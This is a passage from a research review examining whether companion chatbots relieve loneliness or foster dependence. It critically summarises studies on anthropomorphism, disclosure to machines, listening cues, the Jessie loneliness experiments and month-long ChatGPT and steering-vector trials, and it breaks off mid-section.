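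According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026), some researchers have revised the theory to propose that people gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines. *One size fits all?* (2026) offers some support, since its participants treated robots less considerately than people treat one another, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. If the revised theory is correct, an isolated person who chats every evening has had more practice than a newcomer and should be less likely to react to the chatbot as if it were human.

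### Seeing a mind because one wants company

In *On Seeing Human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people guess what is going on inside a thing by starting from what they know best, which is themselves and other people. In their theory, how far each person then treats the thing as human depends on three factors. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit, as it might when a chatbot writes "I missed you". The second is the wish to understand the thing and deal with it effectively. The third is the wish for social connection, which should be strongest in people who lack it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley said that lonely people look for contact the way hungry people look for food.

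The theory became famous through three studies by Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*. In one, as described by The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, people judged whether various gadgets had a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, then answered questions about their own loneliness. The lonelier participants attributed more of these traits to the gadgets. The study had only 20 participants, according to a review that accompanies Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably miss a weaker link, or exaggerate it if it found one.

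In the second study, the researchers made people feel lonely instead of asking whether they were. They gave 99 students a personality questionnaire, then told each student, supposedly based on the answers, that he or she would either end up alone or have rewarding relationships. The forecasts were made up. Students told they would end up alone reported stronger belief in supernatural agents. In the third study, Harvard students watched film clips meant to make them feel lonely, afraid or neither, then picked three traits from a list of 14 to describe a pet. Those in the lonely group more often picked traits such as "thoughtful" or "sympathetic". Fear made no difference, which suggests that unpleasant feelings in general don't explain the effect.

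The two experiments did not involve machines, which people who cite this work for chatbots often overlook. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) write in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that people told they would end up alone attributed more mind to AI agents, but the students in that experiment rated supernatural beings. Calling a dog thoughtful is a smaller step than calling an alarm clock conscious, since dogs do have minds of some kind. The only result about gadgets is the correlation among 20 people, which can't show whether loneliness caused anything.

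The forecast experiment has not held up well either. A reviewer for Peer Community in Registered Reports noted that the Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated published psychology studies, found insufficient evidence that making people feel disconnected strengthens supernatural belief. But the replication's sample of 78 was smaller than the original, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

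#### Loneliness or the search for closeness

Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, again used gadgets, this time in an online study of 178 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism* describes the procedure. Participants first filled in questionnaires on loneliness and several related traits. Some then thought about someone close they could trust, listed six of that person's traits, imagined being with them and wrote a few sentences about it. The others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then rated four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings.

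Lonelier people again saw the gadgets as more human, but attachment anxiety predicted this better than loneliness did. People high in attachment anxiety crave closeness, fear that others will abandon them and watch closely for social signals. Attachment avoidance, a different kind of insecurity, did not predict it. Bartz and her colleagues concluded that people see human traits in objects when they are looking for someone to connect with. If so, an isolated person who has stopped looking would be at less risk than a popular person who constantly fears abandonment.

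Participants who had thought about a close relationship also saw the gadgets as less human than those who had thought about an acquaintance. This is the best experimental evidence that a need for connection affects how people see machines. The experiment had no third group that skipped the exercise, so thinking about an acquaintance may have made the gadgets seem more human, instead of closeness making them seem less so. Thinking about a close relationship is also hard to use as a remedy for the most isolated people, who may have nobody to think of.

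The largest test of whether lonelier people anthropomorphize more found weak to no support for the claim. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) committed to a plan before collecting data, then asked 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. The sample was large enough for a correlation of just 0.07 to be statistically significant. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, called the result a non-replication.

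*Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* acknowledges weaknesses in the replication. Many participants gave the lowest possible answers about the gadgets, which leaves little variation for loneliness to explain. The measures of anthropomorphism hardly agreed with one another, and the gadgets dated from 2008. People might well use the whole scale when rating a chatbot that remembers their birthday. The study found that people saw a gadget as less human if they thought they could control it, which fits the part of the theory about understanding and dealing with things. On loneliness, the replication deserves more weight than the earlier studies because it was much larger and the researchers could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Loneliness therefore seems to matter little, if at all, for gadgets.

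Social isolation has been studied less than loneliness, and the evidence partly points the other way. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* measured loneliness and social ties in 217 adults. Lonelier people reported anthropomorphizing more at present, with a standardized coefficient of 0.21, where 0 would mean no link. But people with more social ties reported anthropomorphizing more overall (0.29), especially in childhood (0.31). Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, also reports three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see human traits in robots. This can still fit the theory, because people who spend their days with others may find it easier to think of anything in human terms. But a shortage of company would then have two opposite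 effects, and it's hard to predict which will be larger.

Guingrich and Graziano suggest why loneliness might be a poor predictor. People who have been lonely for years may come to distrust others and lose interest in meeting them, which would also reduce any motive to find a mind in a machine. The desire to connect should matter instead, and in their three-week trial with the chatbot Replika, people with a stronger desire to connect did anthropomorphize it more. Research on faces suggests something similar. Powers and colleagues (2014), in *Social connection modulates perceptions of animacy*, studied how the need to connect affects judgments of whether a face is alive. Bennett (2014), in *The Lonely Can't Tell Other People From Dolls*, summed up their finding by saying that loneliness makes people less choosy about whom or what they befriend.

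None of these studies shows that people who see a mind in a chatbot later come to depend on it. Petrova (2025), in *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, describes a link between attachment anxiety and problematic chatbot use that is stronger among people who see the technology as human-like. This fits the theory, though such people may also become attached to anything that answers quickly.

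### Confiding because nobody is there

A man who has lost his job may tell a chatbot before he tells his wife. She might be disappointed, worry, or mention it to her sister, and she will know from then on. The chatbot can't think less of him, and he doesn't have to look after its feelings. He can confide in it without believing anything false about it. If it began to seem capable of disappointment, he might not say why he was fired.

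On this explanation, disclosure can rise as perceived humanity falls. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such findings. In health screening, some people are more willing to give personal information to a computer than to a human. When human-like chatbots ask sensitive questions, people sometimes give more respectable and less honest answers. Human-like features in a counselling chatbot can also make people disclose less and seek less help, for instance because they don't want to appear incompetent. In the best-known experiment, by Gale Lucas and colleagues, participants were more willing to open up to a virtual interviewer when they believed that no human was controlling it.

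The same review also reports contrary findings. People may tell a customer service chatbot more when it has a human manner, and human-like looks and language together can encourage disclosure. In services that depend on empathy, such as counselling, some people put less effort into disclosing to a chatbot than to a person, even when the subject embarrasses them.

The topic and purpose of the conversation may explain some of this. A human-like manner probably makes people feel both more welcome and more exposed. Someone reporting how much they drink mainly wants to avoid being judged, while someone grieving wants a reaction. If both effects occur, an experiment that averages over topics could find that a human-like manner has no effect, even though it affects particular people a good deal.

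Isolated users will probably disclose more to a chatbot and find it harder to replace, whatever they think of the machine, because they may have nobody else to tell. But fear of gossip gives them less reason to prefer it, since they know fewer people who might hear. Someone with a close and talkative family may have more to gain from a confidant outside it.

The belief that a chatbot can't repeat what it is told can be mistaken. The company behind it may store the conversation, and Monteith and colleagues list data breaches and user profiling among the risks. If users confide because they believe that nobody is there, telling them that staff may read their messages should make them more guarded, but reminding them that the chatbot is a machine should not.

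### Whether feeling understood is still a mistake

Weizenbaum's users were wrong to credit ELIZA with understanding. It could reply "I am sorry to hear you are sad" to a user who typed "I am not sad", because its pattern matching ignored the "not". A language model takes the "not" into account. If one detail in a message changes, such as whether the user or the user's brother failed the exam, the model's reply will usually change in a way that makes sense.

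Smith and colleagues report that models improved quickly at a test of social reasoning in which they have to work out what a character in a story falsely believes. Models from 2022 and 2023 solved about 20 percent of the tasks. One from 2024 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds, and models have advanced a great deal since.

The term "ELIZA effect" is harder to apply to language models than to ELIZA. Hofstadter used it for attributing more understanding to a computer than is warranted. Hardly any was warranted with ELIZA, so almost any attribution of understanding counted as the effect. Researchers disagree about how much is warranted with a language model. The term still names the tendency, but a high score on a questionnaire no longer shows by itself that the user is mistaken, because some statements go further beyond the evidence than others. Guingrich and Graziano's questionnaire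 includes the statement "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself", and agreeing with that goes much further beyond the evidence than agreeing that the chatbot understood which exam the user meant.

A user who feels understood by a language model is arguably not mistaken, or at least need not be. The reply fits what they said because the program processed it. Judging by the garbled Zoom calls, people don't demand much more from each other. A feeling also isn't true or false in the way a belief is, and someone can feel relieved by an apt reply without having a theory about what produced it. Smith and colleagues note that some scholars think companion chatbots can provide some of the benefits of human relationships.

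The critics they cite think such relationships are a poor imitation, because a chatbot is incapable of genuine empathy. When people say that a friend understands them, they usually mean that the friend has some idea what their experience is like and cares about it. An apt reply from a chatbot is poor evidence of that, particularly when its maker has an interest in keeping the conversation going. Smith and colleagues report that Microsoft judged its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns in a session, and that the average rose from 5 in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. A follow-up question from such a program may be well chosen, but it also raises that number when the user answers.

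The critics have the better case on whether a chatbot cares about its users, though the defenders have the better case on whether it understands what they say. Wrongly believing that a chatbot cares can cause a user practical harm. Monteith and colleagues warn that people with mental illness may not realize that a chatbot can't look after them in a crisis. A user might delay phoning a person who could come and help because they think of the chatbot as someone who already knows how bad things are.

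### What each explanation predicts

None of the three explanations began as a theory of emotional dependence, so the table's predictions about dependence go beyond their original claims. The predictions about reminders are also less certain than they look. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) notes that telling people they are dealing with an AI doesn't remove its social cues, though it may change how people interpret them.

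| | Automatic social response | Seeing a mind because one wants company | Confiding because nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening cues | Affect everyone, including people who know it's a program, though perhaps less once the novelty is gone | Affect people most when they are looking for closeness | Help if they show that the program has followed; a very human manner may put people off |
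| Disclosure | Rises with the cues, as it would with a human listener | Rises as the chatbot seems more human | Rises when nobody seems to be judging, and may fall as the chatbot seems more human |
| Dependence | No greater in isolated users, unless they use the chatbot more | Greatest in people who crave closeness and see a mind in the chatbot, isolated or not | Greatest in people with no other confidant, whatever they believe about the chatbot |
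| Reminders that it's a machine | Change little, because users know already | Weaken the attachment if it rests on belief, but leave the wish for company | Do not reduce disclosure, and may increase it |

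## Laboratory experiments on cues, disclosure and feeling heard

If people react to listening cues by reflex, a cue should have some effect even when the listener understands nothing. Cho and colleagues, whose random backchannels were mentioned earlier, came close to testing this with a program for Amazon's Alexa that couldn't process speech. It asked a question, stayed silent for 7 to 50 seconds, softly said something like "hm", "yeah" or "go on", and fell silent again. The team had first tried to make it say "I am sorry to hear that" after bad news, but Alexa took too long to process several sentences at once.

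### A speaker that could not hear

The researchers recruited 40 people at a large American public university. Each sat alone with the speaker and answered four questions, two about managing time and weekly goals and two about life choices and relationships. Half heard the backchannels and half heard only the questions. On average they talked for almost six minutes.

The backchannels made Alexa seem a better listener, though still a poor one. Participants who heard them rated its active listening at 3.91 out of 10, compared with 2.56 in the other group. They didn't talk longer or use more words, and they felt no more emotionally supported. They were also more irritated by the way Alexa talked (3.70 compared with 2.25). One of them found an interjected "okay" jarring because it seemed that something had triggered the device.

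Part of the gain in the listening rating may have little to do with feeling heard, because a "hm" shows that the device is still on even if nobody takes it as a sign of interest. People normally give smart speakers short commands, so someone who talks to a silent one for a minute can't be sure it is still on. One participant in the silent group wanted Alexa to say "aha" or "I am listening" to show that it was.

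The only direct effect on disclosure was that people who heard the backchannels used more negative emotional words, 0.70 percent of their words compared with 0.40 percent. The researchers estimate that this is about five words per conversation instead of three. People may have opened up a little about their troubles, or the difference may be due to chance. The team compared the groups on four measures of disclosure, and even if backchannels affected none of them, the probability that at least one difference would be statistically significant is nearly one in five.

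In their abstract, however, Cho and colleagues write that backchannels led to more emotional disclosure because participants used more *positive* words. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of positive words, so the claim rests entirely on an indirect effect, the product *a* × *b* from the mediation example. Backchannels raised the ratings of listening (*a*), and people who gave Alexa higher ratings had used more positive words (*b*). The product was 0.29 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.85, which barely excludes zero. The timing also weakens this explanation, because participants rated Alexa after they had spoken. People in a cheerful mood may have used more positive words and then given higher ratings.

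The finding on emotional support is also only indirect. Tran and colleagues nevertheless cite the Alexa study as showing that random backchannels improve perceived support and increase self-disclosure.

Cho and colleagues cite the growing number of isolated people as a reason for their work, but they didn't recruit participants for being isolated. Most were students or recent graduates in their twenties and early thirties, and they don't compare lonelier participants with others. Even if half the participants had been isolated, each program would have had only ten isolated users and ten others, far too few to show whether isolation strengthens the effect.

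### Matching the cue to the story

Tran and colleagues tested a slightly more sophisticated cue, using a robot that says "oh no" at bad news and "oh wow" at good news. They recruited 65 people near Purdue University in Indiana, most of them aged 18 to 24, and analysed data from 60. The robot asked everyone the same nine questions, taken from a longer list that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The first was whether the participant would like to be famous, and later ones included what their most terrible memory was and whose death in the family they would find most disturbing.

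Twenty people talked to a robot that only asked questions. For another twenty, the robot also gave backchannels, and for the last twenty it added a paraphrasing reply after each answer.

On a four-point scale, participants rated the robot's listening at 2.45 without any cues and 2.60 with backchannels alone, a difference well within chance. With the replies added, the rating was 3.40, significantly higher than in either of the other groups. One person in that group praised the robot's insightful questions, although every group heard the same nine scripted questions and the researchers had instructed the language model not to ask any in its replies. In this small example of the ELIZA effect, good paraphrasing apparently made the robot seem curious when it asked scripted questions.

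Participants also talked more when the robot replied. The median participant produced 249 utterances (probably words, since there were only nine answers) with the robot without cues, 500 with the one that gave backchannels and 626 with the one that also replied. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant.

The evidence that people confided anything deeper is weaker. The researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 3 for how much information, thought and feeling it disclosed, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of two people. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. A second analysis, which assumed that disclosure would rise in steps from the first group to the third, found such a trend for information and feelings, but it was barely significant (*p* = 0.049 and 0.046). The median score for feelings rose from 1.44 to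 1.76.

The robot's cues had no detectable effect on closeness, although the intimacy process model suggests they would. Participants in all three groups typically rated their closeness to the robot 2 out of 7. They didn't find the replying robot significantly more empathetic either.

Software scored participants' facial expressiveness from 0 to 100. The median was 17 when the robot only asked questions and about 43 in both other groups. So backchannels visibly affected participants even though they did not rate the robot as a better listener. This fits the idea of an automatic social response, which needn't change anyone's opinion of the machine. Participants may also have been mirroring the robot, whose face moved when it said "oh no".

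Alexa's empty "hm" improved the listening rating and the robot's better-informed "oh no" did not, but with about 20 people per group, the two results are too imprecise to contradict each other. The robot also had a face, so participants could see that it was on even when it was silent. There is clearer evidence that replies work better when they show the program has followed what was said. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes an experiment in which people preferred chatbots that gave personalized feedback to ones that gave generic replies. They judged a generic chatbot more harshly if it had been introduced as an expert, and were pleased with a personalized one that had not been.

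### Comfort after a snub

None of these participants had any particular need for company. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020) tried to create that need by making people feel excluded. At University College London, 128 people each wrote a profile for what they thought was a small social network, but the six other members were scripts. Each participant's profile received one "like", while the others received four on average.

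Half the participants then talked about the experience with Rose, an animated chatbot with a synthetic voice. If they said they had felt ignored, Rose replied "Oh, what a pity! I can't tell you how sorry I am." The other half answered the same questions on a form, which replied "Thank you for your feedback". Afterwards, the people who had talked to Rose rated their mood at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others at 3.45.

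The effect is modest, and sympathy may not explain it. Rose also had a face, told jokes about singing and dancing, and assured people that the other members had probably been distracted, which is more practical comfort than a sympathetic phrase like "what a pity". De Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that they changed empathy and the presence of a chatbot at the same time. Participants mostly chose their answers from menus, so they disclosed very little that could by itself have made them feel better.

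Getting few likes is also very different from social isolation. About a quarter of the participants said they hadn't felt excluded at all, and the rest could go home to their friends. The experiment suggests that sympathy from a program can help with a recent slight, which is a different problem from going a month without visitors.

### Whether people tell a machine more

Some experiments have found that people disclose more to machines than to other people, while others have found that they disclose less or about the same amount. In the best-known experiment favouring machines, published by Lucas in 2014, people opened up more to a supposedly automated interviewer. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites this experiment alongside a finding that employees preferred an AI counsellor to a human one for talking about stress at work. According to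 de Gennaro and colleagues, Lucas's interviews were about mental health, a subject on which people have good reason to fear being judged.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) measured that fear directly in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, which asked American adults about slights such as a rude remark. In three studies, people worried less about what their supporter thought of them when the support came from an AI, and this partly explained why they felt better afterwards. It made no difference whether the human supporter was a colleague or a stranger. Two of the studies were simulations, but people in the third had real conversations. The outcome was well-being rather than disclosure, so the experiments support the usual explanation for Lucas's result more than the result itself.

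Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) randomly assigned people to talk about either a personal concern and how they felt about it or their schedule for the day, and told each person that their partner was either a chatbot or a human. Every partner was in fact human, because chatbots at the time couldn't respond well enough, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Participants who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who talked about their schedules, whatever they believed about the partner. They also disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot. Ho thinks they reacted to it instinctively, as they would to a person.

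This experiment isolates the effect of believing that one's partner is a chatbot, because a person wrote the replies whatever participants had been told. But it had only 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. With about 49 people in each group, the researchers would often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large disadvantage for supposed chatbots than it is evidence of no difference.

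*Digital Confessions*, a larger experiment, had a similar result for disclosure. It assigned 286 people to a human or a chatbot, with either a more or a less empathetic manner, and found no difference between human and chatbot in how intimate people rated their own disclosures. Self-ratings are a weak measure here because people may consider the same confession less intimate when they make it to a program.

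The contrary evidence comes largely from work by Guy Laban. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* mentions an earlier finding that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. The two differed in body, voice and quality of reply, as well as in what people believed they were talking to. Laban's team later removed most of these differences by having 22 adults talk to two chatbots that used the same language, one of them introduced as human. Participants disclosed more to that one, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. The small sample makes this result tentative, but it can't be explained by one chatbot being a better listener.

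Together, these experiments don't support the claim that people generally confide more in machines than in other people, though they may do so when their main worry is being judged. For isolated people, it would be more useful to compare talking to a chatbot with having nobody to talk to.

### When the machine confides first

When one person discloses something personal, the other tends to do the same. In 2000 Youngme Moon, who had worked with Nass on social responses to computers, tested whether a computer could use this tendency to get people to disclose more. According to Cho and colleagues, people became more comfortable disclosing intimate things when the computer first revealed something about itself and moved gradually from superficial matters to intimate ones.

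Later results are less consistent. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, published in October 2026, cites one study in which a self-disclosing chatbot encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time and another in which even deep disclosure by a chatbot failed to foster intimacy. One reason may be that responding with self-disclosure doesn't always help. Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, found that emotional support reduced people's worry more when their conversation partner also self-disclosed. But a chatbot that talked about itself without offering support reduced stress even less than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all.

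*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) reports two randomized studies with 492 participants. German students spent 15 minutes exchanging written answers to increasingly personal questions. Their partner's answers came either from people who had replied to the same questions in a laboratory or from an AI, which The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections* identifies as PaLM 2, a Google language model available in early 2024. When the questions were personal and participants believed that the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people. The AI had disclosed more about itself, which seemed to explain the difference.

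Both the people and the AI had written their answers beforehand, so their answers could not respond to what the participant had just said and contained no real listening cues. Participants still came to feel closer to their partners. The treasured memories that the AI shared were also made up. A companion that tells its user about its day could make the user feel close to it in the same way, even if it listened badly.

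When Kleinert labelled the partner as an AI, people felt less close to it than when it was passed off as human, but still closer than at the start. This condition most resembles an ordinary companion app. The result that made headlines, for AI passed off as human, applies more to fraud.

### Feeling heard, with and without a label

Ho could not use a real chatbot in 2018 because none would have replied well enough, but newer ones do. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California compared messages written by an AI with messages written by people. They separately varied who wrote each message and who the recipient believed wrote it. Recipients felt more heard by the AI's messages than by people's, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. It also concentrated on emotional support, whereas people tend to make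 practical suggestions, which may do less to make someone feel heard.

Recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI, even if it had just moved them. USC's Marshall School of Business reports that loneliness was a large part of the researchers' motivation. The finding matters for lonely people because someone who uses an openly artificial companion always knows that its messages come from an AI.

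The lower ratings make sense, because a program can paraphrase someone accurately without anybody having given up time to do it. Yin and colleagues treat these ratings as an obstacle to making good use of AI's abilities, but the ratings also corrected an error to the extent that recipients had been wrong about who cared.

Low expectations can work in an AI's favour, however. In the other three experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk, people expected less empathy from an AI than from a person, but the AI exceeded their expectations by more, so they judged its support more effective. A program can exceed low expectations without being more empathetic than a human, and the researchers note that expectations may change as people get used to such tools. A user who has talked to a companion every evening for months no longer expects little from it, and may be more disappointed by a clumsy reply than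 impressed by a kind one.

### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive experiments on loneliness, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They built a text companion called Jessie and asked people to rate their current loneliness, on a scale up to 100, before and after a 15-minute session.

In the first of these experiments, online workers chatted with Jessie, chatted with another worker, watched YouTube or did nothing. A fifth group chatted with Jessie while believing it was a person. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after a conversation with Jessie and by 7.1 after one with a human. The 3.1-point fall after watching YouTube was not quite statistically significant. Loneliness rose by 4.9 points after 15 minutes of doing nothing.

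Jessie was compared with a stranger doing the same paid task, so the famous finding that the AI worked as well as a person is little evidence of how it compares with a friend or a sister. The human and chatbot groups had only 46 and 54 members. To show that Jessie worked better than YouTube, the researchers would have to compare the two changes directly. It is not enough that the change was significant for Jessie but not for YouTube.

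They also excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the questionnaire, but found similar results with everyone included. The fifth group is harder to interpret because only 37 percent of its members believed they were talking to a human. The analysis kept only those members, who may have been unusually trusting to begin with.

The first version of Jessie was a poor example of a listener, because the researchers had told the language model that Jessie was "very talkative", always wrote long messages and could talk for hours. This version may have relieved loneliness by being lively company. Later versions had a caring and friendly manner and remembered what the user had said, which makes them more relevant to listening.

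Another experiment with 1,381 people compared this improved companion with two other chatbots that also ran on GPT-4. One was an assistant that helped with any topic but gave no emotional responses. The other could only do grammar, simple arithmetic and unit conversion, and refused everything else. Participants rated how heard they felt, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well the chatbot performed, including whether it kept track of the conversation.

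| Chatbot | Feeling heard (out of 100) | Performance (out of 100) | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 70.6 | 82.3 | −8.7 |
| Assistant | 24.9 | 68.9 | −2.1 |
| Limited chatbot | 11.5 | 51.2 | +0.5 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did. To find out how much of this passed through feeling heard, De Freitas and colleagues calculated an indirect effect. The companion raised feeling heard by 45.8 points over the assistant, and, working back from their result, each extra point went with about 0.133 points more relief:

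*a* × *b* = 45.8 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1

On this calculation, feeling heard accounts for nearly the whole difference. Performance accounts for about 1.2 points. (The paper gives 2.7 for this comparison and 1.2 for the one with the limited chatbot, but its own group averages fit only if the two figures are the other way round.)

This is the strongest laboratory evidence that feeling heard is part of how a chatbot helps. It also complicates the supposed chain, because the step that should lead towards dependence also leads to relief. But *b* is still a correlation. People filled in the loneliness scale and the feeling-heard items one after the other, and someone who had just had a pleasant quarter of an hour would probably give more positive answers to both.

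The experiment also can't show which of the companion's features made people feel heard. The companion was called Jessie, and the other two were called "AI assistant". While a reply was being prepared, the screen showed that Jessie was writing, or that the AI assistant was processing a request. The other two also appear to have marked each message as generated by an AI system. Yin and colleagues had found that such a label alone makes people feel less heard, so some of the 45.8 points may be due to how Jessie was presented rather than to anything it wrote.

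Asking people about loneliness before the chat could have given away the purpose of the study. In a final experiment, the researchers asked 713 people only afterwards. The average loneliness score was 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked to the limited chatbot. The limited chatbot, which refuses to discuss anything except grammar, might have widened this gap by making people lonelier, but in the previous experiment loneliness had hardly changed among people who used it. The companion therefore seems to reduce loneliness, at least immediately after the chat.

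### The same conversation for a week

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days, while a control group only reported their loneliness once a day. The main analysis covered the 314 people in the chat group and 362 in the control group who completed the week. Across all sessions, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. People who sent more messages tended to feel more relief, though they may have sent more because the conversation was going well.

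The chat group was less lonely than the control group after its sessions but not before them, and the difference after sessions was significant on four of the seven days. The researchers' model puts the control group's loneliness at roughly 36, about five points above the chat group's average after a session and almost the same as the chat group's 36.6 beforehand. So the experiment gives no sign that the relief lasted until the next day. Loneliness also fell gradually in both groups during the week. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that even a daily questionnaire may have felt like someone checking in.

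More people dropped out of the chat group than the control group, 23 percent against 14, perhaps because its daily task took 20 minutes instead of one or two. The results were similar when the researchers included those who left early. The participants were American adults, about 40 years old on average. Their average starting score, in the mid-thirties out of 100, doesn't suggest severe loneliness. The researchers did not select for isolation or report whether isolated people benefited more or less.

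### From one session to dependence

None of these experiments measured emotional dependence, which has no time to develop in a single session. They also didn't study people who had lost access to a chatbot they relied on. The length of a session isn't evidence of attachment either, because the researchers decided when most of the conversations would end and paid participants to attend.

First sessions are also unrepresentative. In the week-long experiment, relief was greatest on the first day and smaller on the following six, so an experiment that stops after one conversation will tend to overestimate the relief from later ones. The effect of the cues may also fade, if people respond to them partly because they are new, or it may build up as the user comes to feel known. A single-session experiment can't show which happens.

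A laboratory experiment can show whether a conversation changes what people want to do next, which is an early step in any route to dependence. In an earlier experiment of this kind, described by de Gennaro and colleagues, people with a strong need to belong were less willing to try to connect with other humans after talking to a virtual agent, but only if the agent behaved in an empathetic way that built rapport. For isolated users to be at particular risk, the effect of a conversation would have to depend on the user's social needs in this way.

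De Gennaro and colleagues equate a strong need to belong with being lonely or isolated, but it is closer to the desire to connect. The result could also be harmless if participants' desire for company had only been satisfied for a while. People who have just had a satisfying conversation with a friend may also be less keen to meet a stranger, which doesn't mean that friendship makes them reclusive.

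Whether this relief is harmless depends on what happens over the following days. If it wears off overnight, a person could return to the chatbot each evening, perhaps even when a neighbour suggests a walk. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers behind the loneliness experiments, wondered in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton whether people might stop looking for human company because they had become so comfortable with the machine. He said the long-term effects need more research.

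## Trials that change how the chatbot behaves

Two large trials from 2025 tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people dependent on it by randomly assigning people to different versions for about a month. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people type or speak to versions of ChatGPT that had been given different instructions, and their final analysis found no effect of the version on dependence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the inner workings of a language model to make it warmer or colder, and found that people became more attached to the warmer versions.

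### A month with ChatGPT

Fang's team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third of them typed to the ordinary version, which ran on GPT-4o. Another third spoke to a neutral voice with a more professional manner. The rest spoke to an "engaging" voice, instructed to be more responsive and more expressive in its intonation and in what it said. This instruction covers listening cues such as a sympathetic tone and, presumably, warmer acknowledgements and closer attention to what the user has just said. But an expressive voice is also livelier company, so the instruction changed more than the listening cues.

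The researchers also randomized the topic. Some participants talked about anything they liked. Others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology. Combining the three modes with the three kinds of conversation produced nine groups of about 109 people each.

The questionnaires covered loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. The dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and measures how much users need the chatbot and how distressed they are without it, which is close to this report's definition of dependence.

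In the revised abstract, now titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the team reports no significant effect of any of the conditions. In the March 2025 version, they had reported that people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage faded among heavy users. That version is still in circulation, and anyone who cites this trial for a benefit of voice is citing it.

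A weakness in the March analysis may explain the change. It compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, but the mode affected how long they spent. Typists averaged 4.35 minutes a day, users of the neutral voice 5.56 and users of the engaging voice 6.16. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most typists, while someone who used the engaging voice for six minutes was about average. Keen users tended to be more dependent, so this comparison can make voice seem protective even if it has no effect.

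In the revised results, participants who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had. In the March figures, daily time was linked most strongly to dependence and less strongly to loneliness. OpenAI's analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also links heavy use to signs of dependence. But nobody randomized how long people talked, so something else, such as a bad month, could explain both the heavy use and the worse outcomes. The same caution applies to Fang and colleagues' finding that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were more dependent.

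After a week of use, the average dependence score was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale, so there was little dependence to explain. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. More than 70 percent had never used a companion chatbot. The trial is reasonable evidence that an engaging voice doesn't make such people dependent within a month, but much weaker evidence about someone who seeks out a companion chatbot and talks to it all evening.

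### How to set a chatbot's warmth

Fang's team changed ChatGPT's manner by giving it written instructions. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, known as its activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers add it to the activations at one layer, and this shifts the style of everything the model writes:

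*steered activations* = *A* + *λv*

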